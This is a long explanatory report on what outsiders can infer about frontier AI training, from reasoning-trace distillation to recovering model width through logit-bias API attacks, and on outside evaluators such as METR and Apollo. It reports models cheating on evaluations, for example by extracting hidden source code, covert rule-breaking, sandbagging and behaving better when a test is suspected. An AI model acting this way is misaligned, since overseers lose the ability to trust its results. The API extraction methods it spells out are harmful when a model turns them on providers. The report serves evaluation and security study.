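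If the similarity does come from Claude, Moonshot and Z.AI could have trained on the Claude 3.7 Sonnet traces that Anthropic once showed to users, on Claude's visible answers, or on web pages that contained either. The comparison also doesn't test the agencies' main claims, which concern Claude Fable 5 for Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.5 for Z.AI. The group took its opening words from different models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Even firm proof of distillation would identify only one part of Kimi-K3's training, and it wouldn't show how Anthropic trained Opus.

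### Two recipes that produce the same traces

Suppose two laboratories train models to find greatest common divisors. Laboratory A uses reinforcement learning with a grader that checks only the final answer. Its model learns to end 90% of its traces by dividing both numbers by the result, because this catches mistakes. Laboratory B uses no reinforcement learning and instead fine-tunes its model on traces from A's model until it is exactly as likely as A's to produce any given trace.

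A reader now gets 1,000 traces, of which 900 end with the check, and wants to know which recipe produced them. The rule for updating the odds is

odds of A after reading = odds of A before × P(traces | A) / P(traces | B)

where P(traces | A) is the probability that a model trained by recipe A would write these traces. If we look only at the check, that probability is 0.9⁹⁰⁰ × 0.1¹⁰⁰ for both recipes. The ratio is 1, so the reader has learned nothing about which recipe it was. Since the two models write every trace with the same probability, reading the rest of the text wouldn't help, and neither would another million traces.

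Fine-tuning rarely copies a model this well. If B's model included the check only 85% of the time, the ratio for the same 1,000 traces would be (0.9/0.85)⁹⁰⁰ × (0.1/0.15)¹⁰⁰, or about 54,000, and the reader could be almost certain they came from A. But the reader would have to know that recipe A leads to 90% and recipe B to 85%. To learn that, someone would have to train similar models both ways, and a real laboratory could have used many other recipes.

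Outsiders faced this difficulty in trying to work out how o1 was trained. Soon after its release, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 1*, studied the traces that OpenAI had published and proposed that o1 had learned from complete records of exploration, including wrong turns. They used a search program to explore many solutions and combined the branches into long traces. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) adds that a language model wrote the missing reflections on what had gone wrong. A small model trained on 327 such examples scored about 8 points higher on MATH-500 than when it was trained on ordinary worked solutions. The group called this approach the most crucial part of o1's technology that it had "successfully decoded".

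*Scaling of Search and Learning* also centred its plan for reproducing o1 on search and rewards for intermediate steps. R1-Zero then learned to reconsider its work without either. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that fine-tuning makes it easier to train a model to reason at length but isn't strictly necessary. Search, fine-tuning and plain reinforcement learning can therefore all produce a model that backtracks and corrects itself. OpenAI hasn't said whether o1's training used search, so Qin and colleagues may have been right, but they couldn't have established that from the traces.

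An outsider who can query a model as well as read its outputs can learn more than one who can only read them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the well-known example of a program rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Recordings of its successful games wouldn't reveal this, but moving the coin would. Panfilov's group ran a similar test by changing the first words of a model's reasoning, although the result still had several possible explanations.

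### What a hint is worth

Much of the training recipe has no direct effect on the wording of a trace. A trace about divisors doesn't reveal how many mathematics questions the developer used, what share of the data was code, how many attempts the model made at each question, or how much compute training used. It also doesn't show what the developer tried and abandoned. A reader couldn't tell from R1's traces, for instance, that DeepSeek had tried grading each step of the reasoning and given up.

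A competitor might not need all this if the traces contained hints about which method works. Suppose a laboratory has ten promising methods, only one of which works, and tests them one at a time. It will need an average of 5.5 tests to find the right one. A hint that narrows the choice to two methods reduces that average to 1.5, saving four expensive tests. Qin and colleagues published their failures as well as their successes to help other researchers avoid unnecessary tests in this way.

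OpenAI's launch of o1 was a large hint of this kind, and four months later DeepSeek and Moonshot had models that reasoned at length. It isn't clear how much the hint helped, since DeepSeek already had its reinforcement learning algorithm.

After choosing a method, a laboratory still has to make it work. Moonshot AI's founder says in KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder* that the main issue in reinforcement learning is how to tune the model properly. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found that more computing tends to produce better reasoning but doesn't guarantee it, and that reward design matters a great deal. Guha and colleagues already knew their method but still ran more than 1,000 trials to find a good set of traces for fine-tuning, so saving four tests would have made little difference to them.

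Hints about the basic method are also less useful now than in 2024, because DeepSeek and others have published working recipes. A competitor could still learn from the length of Opus's traces. If Opus reaches equally good answers in a fifth of the tokens that Kimi-K3 uses, much shorter reasoning is possible, and it may help to reward a model for it. But Anthropic charges for every token of reasoning, so any customer can estimate the length from the bill without seeing the trace.

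## Model dimensions recovered from output probabilities

Clues in reasoning traces are hard to check, but outsiders have calculated exact numbers from output probabilities. In early 2024, two teams independently found that OpenAI's API revealed one internal dimension of its models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, measured it for five models, and OpenAI confirmed all five figures. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated it for gpt-3.5-turbo, then one of ChatGPT's models.

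The dimension is the model's width, which is the length of the internal vector it computes before picking each token. This vector is a list of numbers, typically a few thousand, that encodes what the model has computed about the text so far. The model's final layer turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. GPT-4's vocabulary had about 100,000 tokens, so the list of scores is much longer than the internal vector.

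### Why the scores give away the width

The final layer is a fixed matrix, W, with one row for each token and one column for each number in the internal vector. The model computes a token's score by multiplying each number in the token's row by the matching number in the vector and adding the results. In a toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two, for example, W has five rows and two columns.

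| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, vector (1, 1) | Prompt B, vector (1, −1) | Prompt C, vector (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "21" | 2, 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| "7" | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| "3" | 0, 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| "1" | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| "the" | −1, 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

An outsider can see from the scores alone that column C equals twice column A plus column B. The column for any further prompt will also be a combination of A and B, because the model has only two internal numbers to vary. The rank is the largest number of columns in which none is a combination of the others. Here it is two, the same as the model's width.

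For any number of prompts, the table of scores is

S = W × H

where H holds the internal vectors side by side. If the width is d, W has d columns, so the rank of S can't exceed d. It equals d if the prompts are varied enough and no column of W is redundant. The outsider therefore keeps adding prompts until the rank stops rising.

APIs return the logarithms of probabilities instead of scores, but this makes little difference because the two differ only by a constant for each prompt. For prompt A, the log-probabilities are −0.57, −1.57 and three of −2.57, which are the scores minus 3.57. Subtracting each column's average removes this constant.

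Rounding is a bigger problem, because it stops any column from being an exact combination of the others. Both teams therefore computed singular values, which measure how much the columns vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sharp drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after the 2,047th value. Carlini and colleagues' estimates were within one of the true width for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, because the model barely uses 11 of its directions.

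### Getting the scores through the API

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let users set a "logit bias", a number added to a chosen token's score. Together, these features let users work out every token's score relative to the top token's.

Suppose the toy model's API shows only the two most likely tokens, which for prompt A are "21" and "7". The outsider adds 10 to the score of "1", raising it from 1 to 11. The API now shows "1" ahead of "21" by 8, so without the added 10, "1" must be 2 behind. With five visible tokens, each request gives four scores, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 requests per prompt. Finding only the width takes far fewer requests, since any fixed set with more tokens than the width is enough.

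Finlayson and colleagues found that someone who already has enough columns can work out all of a new prompt's scores from just some of them. For example, if a new prompt gives "21" a score of 4 and "7" a score of 3, the only combination of columns A and B that fits is 1.5 × A − 0.5 × B, so the other scores must be 2, 1 and 3. The researchers estimated that this would cut the number of requests needed for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo from 25,000 to about 800.

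### The models and the costs

OpenAI gave Carlini's group permission to test its models. The group measured the width of all five models it tested but extracted the whole final layer of only two.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
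| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI asked the group not to publish the two gpt-3.5 widths, and the group deleted its data. Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate for a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo, at a cost of under $1,000. Their singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They thought faulty outputs had inflated this number, and guessed that the true width was 4,096 because widths are traditionally powers of two. That reason is weak, since babbage-002's width of 1,536 isn't a power of two. The measurement is better evidence for an upper limit of about 4,650 than for a width of 4,096.

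The recovered final layers of ada and babbage matched the real ones closely, except that an outsider can't tell how the columns are mixed. In the toy model, the outsider could replace W's real columns with A and B, which are different but produce all the same scores when paired with suitable internal vectors. Carlini and colleagues proved that an outsider can't tell from outputs alone which version is real.

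The researchers also worked out how ada and babbage rescale the internal vector before the final layer. One method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the vector's average, which removes one direction, while a common alternative skips this step. When the researchers subtracted the average score list from each list, the rank fell by one, which showed that both models used LayerNorm.

Finlayson and colleagues used the set of possible score lists to detect changes to a model. If the scores change but still fit the old set, the developer has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the set itself changes, the developer has probably retrained the whole model. The method reveals no more than this about training, so it doesn't show what data or grader the developer used.

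### What Google and OpenAI changed

Carlini's group warned the companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, according to the group's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Both restricted requests that combined logit bias with log-probabilities. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models weren't vulnerable.

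OpenAI's customers noticed the change before they knew the reason. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user reported that a bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the log-probabilities. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user noted that the API now showed 20 log-probabilities instead of five.

This meant the measurement took more requests, but it was still possible. For prompt A, an outsider can raise the bias on "1" until the model picks it over "21". That takes a bias of 2, so the score for "1" must be 2 lower than the score for "21". The best version of this method in Carlini's paper needs 3.7 requests per score, about 15 times as many as before. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes the same approach as workable on OpenAI's API.

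A developer could also fake the width. Carlini's group made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding dummy dimensions filled with random noise. OpenAI's confirmation is therefore important evidence for the 2024 figures.

### Later methods

The rank can also be estimated without logit bias. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) assumed an API that returns only the log-probability of the token the model picks. They sent strings of random characters, which make the next token very unpredictable, and repeated each string until the model had picked each of the same few thousand tokens for nearly all the strings. They could then estimate the rank as before. They also used response times to estimate the number of layers.

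Across 32 open models, the group's estimates of the width were off by 23% on average, and four were exactly right. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, estimates of the number of layers and parameters were off by about half, even when the group supplied the correct width. The method typically needed 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million. The largest runs drew 20 billion samples, over a thousand times as many as the exchanges in the campaigns that Anthropic reported. The group didn't try the method on a closed model, and a company would probably notice sampling on this scale.

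Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, used logit bias without any log-probabilities. They recovered a tiny open model's width (64) and final layer from about 14,300 token choices for each of at least 96 prompts. By exploiting rounding errors, they also recovered the constant that normally can't be determined from probabilities. They tested parts of the method on larger open models but not on commercial services.

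Another method could remove about half of the remaining uncertainty about the final layer. Because models rescale the internal vector to a fixed length, their score lists lie on a high-dimensional ellipsoid, whose shape partly reveals how the columns are mixed. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) fitted this ellipsoid for a 1-million-parameter model. They estimated that the data alone would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the calculation would take thousands of years.

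Of the new methods, the one in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* needs the fewest requests, only one. Zhang, Rando and colleagues used it to infer the number format of a model's scores. A 16-bit format allows only certain values, so they searched for a constant that would shift all 20 log-probabilities onto allowed values. They found that GPT-4 used 32-bit scores and GPT-4o used a 16-bit format.

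### What the large providers show now

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, requested log-probabilities through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of models. They received between 5 and 20 log-probabilities from 23% of the endpoints they could reach, including those for all of xAI's models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Their result is better evidence than the statement in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider offering log-probabilities, because they tried the endpoints. According to *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), Google's Vertex AI platform returned log-probabilities but the ordinary Gemini API didn't.

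OpenAI still offers logit bias on some models, but its reasoning models are more restricted. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 forum thread, a user quoted the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". However, a user in *GPT-5.1/5.2* reported getting log-probabilities from both models with reasoning switched off. If OpenAI uses the same final layer in both modes, a width measured with reasoning off would also apply with it on.

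### What the width is worth

The width helps to estimate a model's size. For a model built like Meta's Llama 3 8B, the formula that Ellis and colleagues use comes to roughly

parameters = 2 × V × d + 13 × L × d²

where V is the vocabulary size, d the width and L the number of layers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, a 32-layer model would have about 7.8 billion parameters and a 64-layer model about 14.8 billion. The estimate could be far too low for a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative blocks of parameters and uses only a few for each token. Finlayson and colleagues gave this caveat when they suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo had about 7 billion active parameters.

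A competitor could use such an estimate to guess what a model costs to run, which may be why OpenAI wanted the gpt-3.5 widths kept private. But an outsider can't learn anything about the training data, graders or stages from the width. DeepSeek trained V3, R1-Zero and R1 from the same base model using different recipes, and neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning changes the width, so an outsider would get the same number for all three.

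The final layer isn't much use to a competitor either. At a width of 4,096, it would hold about 410 million of the 7.8 billion parameters, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it. Full probabilities could in principle help train a student model, but at 800 requests per token, collecting them for one 5,000-token trace would take 4 million requests, so ordinary distillation from text is far cheaper.

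### Probabilities in legitimate tests

Researchers often need output probabilities for tests unrelated to model width. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) tests how well models follow what people think about each other's thoughts. To compare the probabilities of "true" and "false" in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the researchers used logit bias with log-probabilities, the same combination that Carlini's group exploited.

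Chauvin and colleagues use log-probabilities to check whether a provider has changed a model. They send the letter "x" every hour and compare the log-probabilities of the reply's first token. In tests on open models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and it would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Evaluators could use it to check that the public is still getting the model they tested.

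If a developer gives an evaluator the probabilities of all tokens, the evaluator can calculate the model's width from ordinary test results. The number of probability lists needed is slightly larger than the width, and the model produces a new list for every token it writes, so a single 5,000-token answer could be enough for a width of 4,096. The developer couldn't detect this from the requests, because the evaluator wouldn't have to send unusual ones.

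The developer can prevent this if the test needs only a few tokens. If the API returns probabilities only for "true" and "false", the table of scores has two rows, and its rank can't exceed two however many questions the evaluator asks. If the test needs the full list, the developer must trust the evaluator not to do the calculation or not to publish the result.

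## Outside evaluators who were given full reasoning

Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI let METR examine the model's reasoning. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR could read the kind of text that the people behind the July 2026 campaign had to extract with tricks.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for this work, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. A company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. METR didn't need the developer's cooperation to test DeepSeek-R1 because the model is open.

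### What METR received

METR used an AI monitor to review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review detected many cases of cheating and helped establish that GPT-5 probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. Lucas Sato of METR said that the public version of the evaluation leaves out details of the checklist, some context about an interim report and some longer extracts from the traces, but that none of this affected the conclusions. A few extracts would be nearly useless for distillation, so OpenAI was probably concerned about something else, such as what the text might suggest about training.

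METR described its access in more detail that November, when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. METR received an early version on 4 November, access to its reasoning on 5 November, and a second version on 7 November. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November.

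OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve that report. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

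The table compares those terms with the ones METR reported for GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026), and internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026).

| Evaluation | Reasoning | Other material | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Visible in 81 transcripts | Written assurances about training | OpenAI had to approve the report |
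| Internal models at four companies, early 2026 | Visible | Non-public evidence about the control of AI agents | Each company approved the use of its non-public evidence |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Raw | A "railfree" version of the model; answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Visible for 10 business days | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR signed off the final text |

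The terms with the four companies gave METR the most freedom. According to METR's announcement of the results, each company received a private report and decided which non-public evidence METR could use. METR sent the companies the public draft a week before publication but did not seek their approval. However, companies could also leave the exercise silently. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with them, that it was reluctant to contest redactions, and that it sometimes held back unflattering claims.

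### Apollo, a competitor and a government institute

Apollo Research has read raw reasoning from OpenAI's models as OpenAI's research partner. The o3 excerpts about graders and hidden tests came from a joint publication, so OpenAI helped decide what to print. In another joint project, published in September 2025, they trained o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often in its traces that it might be in a test. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from behaving well when it suspected a test, a possibility that its actions alone would not have revealed.

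Apollo, which also had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the model said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model might have been worse at recognising tests, or it might have recognised them without saying so. The second explanation is plausible because METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in the same model.

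In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and each published its results in August. They described this as API access with some safeguards relaxed, which isn't the same as access to raw traces. A competitor has the computing power and a reason to train on whatever it collects. That summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. A developer that allows a competitor's tests but bars its ordinary use has to tell the two apart.

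Government institutes are less likely to build a competing product. In September 2025 OpenAI publicly described how it had helped the UK's AI Security Institute look for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It gave the institute versions of its models that would answer dangerous requests, details of how the safeguards worked, and the reasoning of the models that monitor users' conversations. OpenAI did not publish its agreement with the institute.

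### What the reasoning adds to a safety test

An evaluator can catch some misbehaviour without seeing any reasoning. METR ran a monitor over 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's attempts at programming and research tasks, most of them without visible reasoning. The monitor flagged 27 attempts as possible cheating, and METR's staff confirmed 14. For these, the model's commands and their results were usually enough evidence.

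Finding cheating matters because it can change an evaluation's main result. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, but didn't consider either number a reliable measurement. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

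Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, is much harder to detect from actions. A model that pretends it can't fix a bug may run the same commands as one that really can't, so evaluators look in the trace for a decision to fail. Of METR's 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, 31 came from long AI research tasks and 50 from scenarios designed to tempt models into sabotage or other harmful behaviour. METR staff read 30 of the transcripts and used a monitor to screen the rest. The monitor flagged seven for sandbagging, all of them false alarms. In an earlier test it had caught 79% of artificial examples.

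A sample of 81 traces can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose GPT-5.1-Codex-Max planned to underperform in 1% of its attempts and its traces always showed this. The chance that 81 traces would include no such case is 0.99⁸¹, or 44%. With traces from all 385 attempts, the chance would be 2%. METR says it hopes to analyse the reasoning from all its main tests in future.

Reasoning summaries would make this kind of search less reliable because a second model writes them and may leave out important details. A plan to fail might be one sentence in a trace of several thousand tokens, and a summariser could omit it as unimportant. If a summary contains no such plan, the evaluator can't tell whether the model never had one or the summariser left it out. Summarising also removes unusual wording, which METR tracks from one model to the next because a change might mean that the traces have become harder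 to monitor. For example, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max wrote about "code illusions" when considering solutions that might be invalid.

The developer could instead search the raw traces itself and give the evaluator only the results. This would keep the traces private, but the evaluator would depend on the developer's monitor and its choice of what to look for, which an evaluation is supposed to check.

Full traces have limits too. In a study of automated monitoring, METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, its trace almost always contained enough for a monitor to notice. But a model may not need any written reasoning to decide to give a wrong answer. METR also has to know whether training has taught a model to leave misaligned reasoning out of its traces. OpenAI assured METR that it had put no direct pressure on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max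 to hide such reasoning, and METR took this on trust. Anthropic accidentally trained on some of its models' traces, which shows that a developer can be wrong about this without knowing it.

METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. It concluded that pre-release tests can't distinguish a safer model from a more secretive one, and that doing so requires "deep access to internal systems".

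### What an evaluator could copy

METR's November 2025 evaluation gives enough detail to estimate how much reasoning an evaluator could collect. It included 385 attempts at about 100 tasks. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt, though the model gained little after 5 million. Much of that would be resent text, so suppose that 2% of the 5 million tokens, or 100,000, were new reasoning, and that each attempt took 50 steps, each with its own trace.

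| Collection | Attempts or questions | Separate traces | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's transcripts with visible reasoning | 81 | About 1,600 | About 3 million |
| All 385 attempts, had their reasoning been visible | 385 | About 19,000 | About 39 million |
| s1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.7 million |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10,000 | 10,000, rebuilt from summaries | About 50 million |

(The first row counts 50 steps for each of the 31 research attempts and one for each of the other 50.)

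METR's visible reasoning has about as many tokens as the s1 set, and the reasoning from all 385 attempts would be several times larger. But the s1 questions covered a wide range of subjects, while METR's 31 long transcripts cover only a handful of tasks. Training on them might teach a student model how a leading model plans an experiment or decides to abandon one, but would be unlikely to produce the broad gains seen in s1. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges covered 260,000 tasks, MiniMax collected nearly 700 times as many complete attempts as METR made.

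A dishonest evaluator, however, could also send requests that weren't part of its tests. At 20 requests a minute for eight hours a day, it could send 96,000 requests in the 10 business days that METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1, more than enough to repeat either experiment with full traces. METR might therefore have been able to collect much more data than it needed for its evaluation.

METR could make only limited guesses about training from the traces. It saw somewhat less non-standard language than in GPT-5's traces, which might reflect a change in training, a different mix of tasks or chance. Some details could mislead a reader. For example, one trace includes a note that 76 of 117 problems have solutions in Rust, a programming language. The note describes the files for METR's task, but could be mistaken for a fact about OpenAI's training data.

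Reasoning traces don't show most of the training recipe, and METR learned more about it from OpenAI's brief answers to its questions. OpenAI told METR that the model's abilities were in line with the increase in effective training compute. METR had also guessed that OpenAI might have similar models in internal use 60 days before release, and confidential information from OpenAI allowed it to make a more confident estimate.

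### What METR saw inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staffing data, surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR says it also reviewed measurements from initial training and reinforcement learning, the computing used in each area, and forecasts for a future model.

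*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR relied on records and interviews, so the most sensitive material in this assessment didn't come from reading those models' traces.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

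Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

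Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because internal records can describe the results of expensive decisions in a few words. If they showed that tripling the computing for reinforcement learning on programming barely improved the model, a competitor who learned this could skip the same experiment. A million traces from the finished model wouldn't reveal it, since the model has no record of the runs Anthropic compared. But the redacted evidence might be less useful than Anthropic fears. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, even for researchers who could ask Anthropic's staff about it.

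The redactions make METR's conclusions harder to check. For example, Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR's judgment that none seems likely to stop the acceleration. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for the assessment.

METR also used internal records to compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR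 agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

### Protections and their costs

Query limits prevent an evaluator from collecting enough text to train a good student model, but finding rare behaviour can take as many traces as distillation. For a 95% chance of seeing something that a model does once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 3,000 traces, three times as many as were used to train s1. A tight limit also leaves too few queries to repeat work after an accident, as METR had to do after a bug in November 2025.

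A developer could limit the number of *different* prompts instead. Three thousand attempts at 20 scenarios are useful for measuring how often a model sandbags, but they make a poor training set. However, the evaluator tests fewer situations and may miss a problem that appears only in the others. Neither limit hides the model's width if the interface also returns output probabilities.

A developer can keep reasoning traces in-house by having evaluators read them on its own systems. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents such access as an alternative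 to publishing information that is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

This arrangement also reduces the risk that someone will steal the text from the evaluator. According to METR (2026), attackers stole one of its keys for public models in March 2026 and used up a lot of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information either time, but it called both incidents near-misses. Working inside the developer's systems avoids some of this danger, though evaluators can still remember numbers they see there. They may also have to do without their own software, and the developer could watch what they look at.

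The developer can also keep a record of an evaluator's requests. OpenAI gave METR visible reasoning for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only through a service without "zero data retention", a setting that prevents the developer from storing the data. The developer could use stored requests to detect an evaluator collecting training examples, but it would also have copies of the evaluator's private test questions. If these were used in training, later scores would be meaningless. That risk may be why none of METR's 81 transcripts came from its largest set of programming tasks, though METR doesn't give a reason.

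Deleting the traces after an evaluation protects them from later theft or a change of management, but it also prevents the evaluator from rechecking old results. An evaluator who learned what o3 meant by "watchers" only after deleting its traces couldn't go back and count how often the word appeared. The developer can't easily confirm the deletion, and deletion doesn't affect a student model already trained on the traces.

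A contract can forbid evaluators from training on the traces they receive. METR doesn't sell a competing model, so such a rule would barely restrict it unless the wording also forbade training a monitor to recognise sandbagging. The rule matters more when an evaluator builds models. Anthropic is in early talks about evaluations with Hugging Face, which trains its own models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. This requirement guards against evaluators who want the company to do well, but not against those who want to compete with it.

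Restricting access limits how many people could leak a secret. At METR, only the researchers working on an evaluation can generate or read the model's outputs, and everyone refers to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". METR (2026) also warns staff about less obvious leaks, including calendar entries, bets on public prediction markets, and statements that METR *doesn't* have access to a model. If staff deny access when they don't have it, people can work out when they do. These precautions are especially useful for internal records, because a single sentence from them can be valuable. But they leave fewer colleagues to spot mistakes or compare the traces with those of another company's model. A competitor would need a stricter separation, keeping the people who run the tests apart from those who train its models.

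Publication review keeps secrets out of the evaluator's public report, but it can also suppress criticism. Anthropic's arrangement with METR handles this better than OpenAI's, because METR can publish its conclusions about risk and disclose that evidence is missing. Readers still can't check the evidence. Mowshowitz proposes that Congress ask to see the full report, which would at least let someone outside both organisations judge whether the redactions were necessary.

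A developer could also watermark the traces it gives to each evaluator. Ma and colleagues did this by rewriting the traces, but that would remove the exact wording evaluators need. Slightly changing how the model picks its tokens would add a subtler mark and preserve more of the original style, but the evaluator would then be testing a slightly different model from the one the public gets. A watermark can help identify who trained on the traces only after the training has happened, and it can't reveal that an evaluator read an internal record and described its contents to a competitor.
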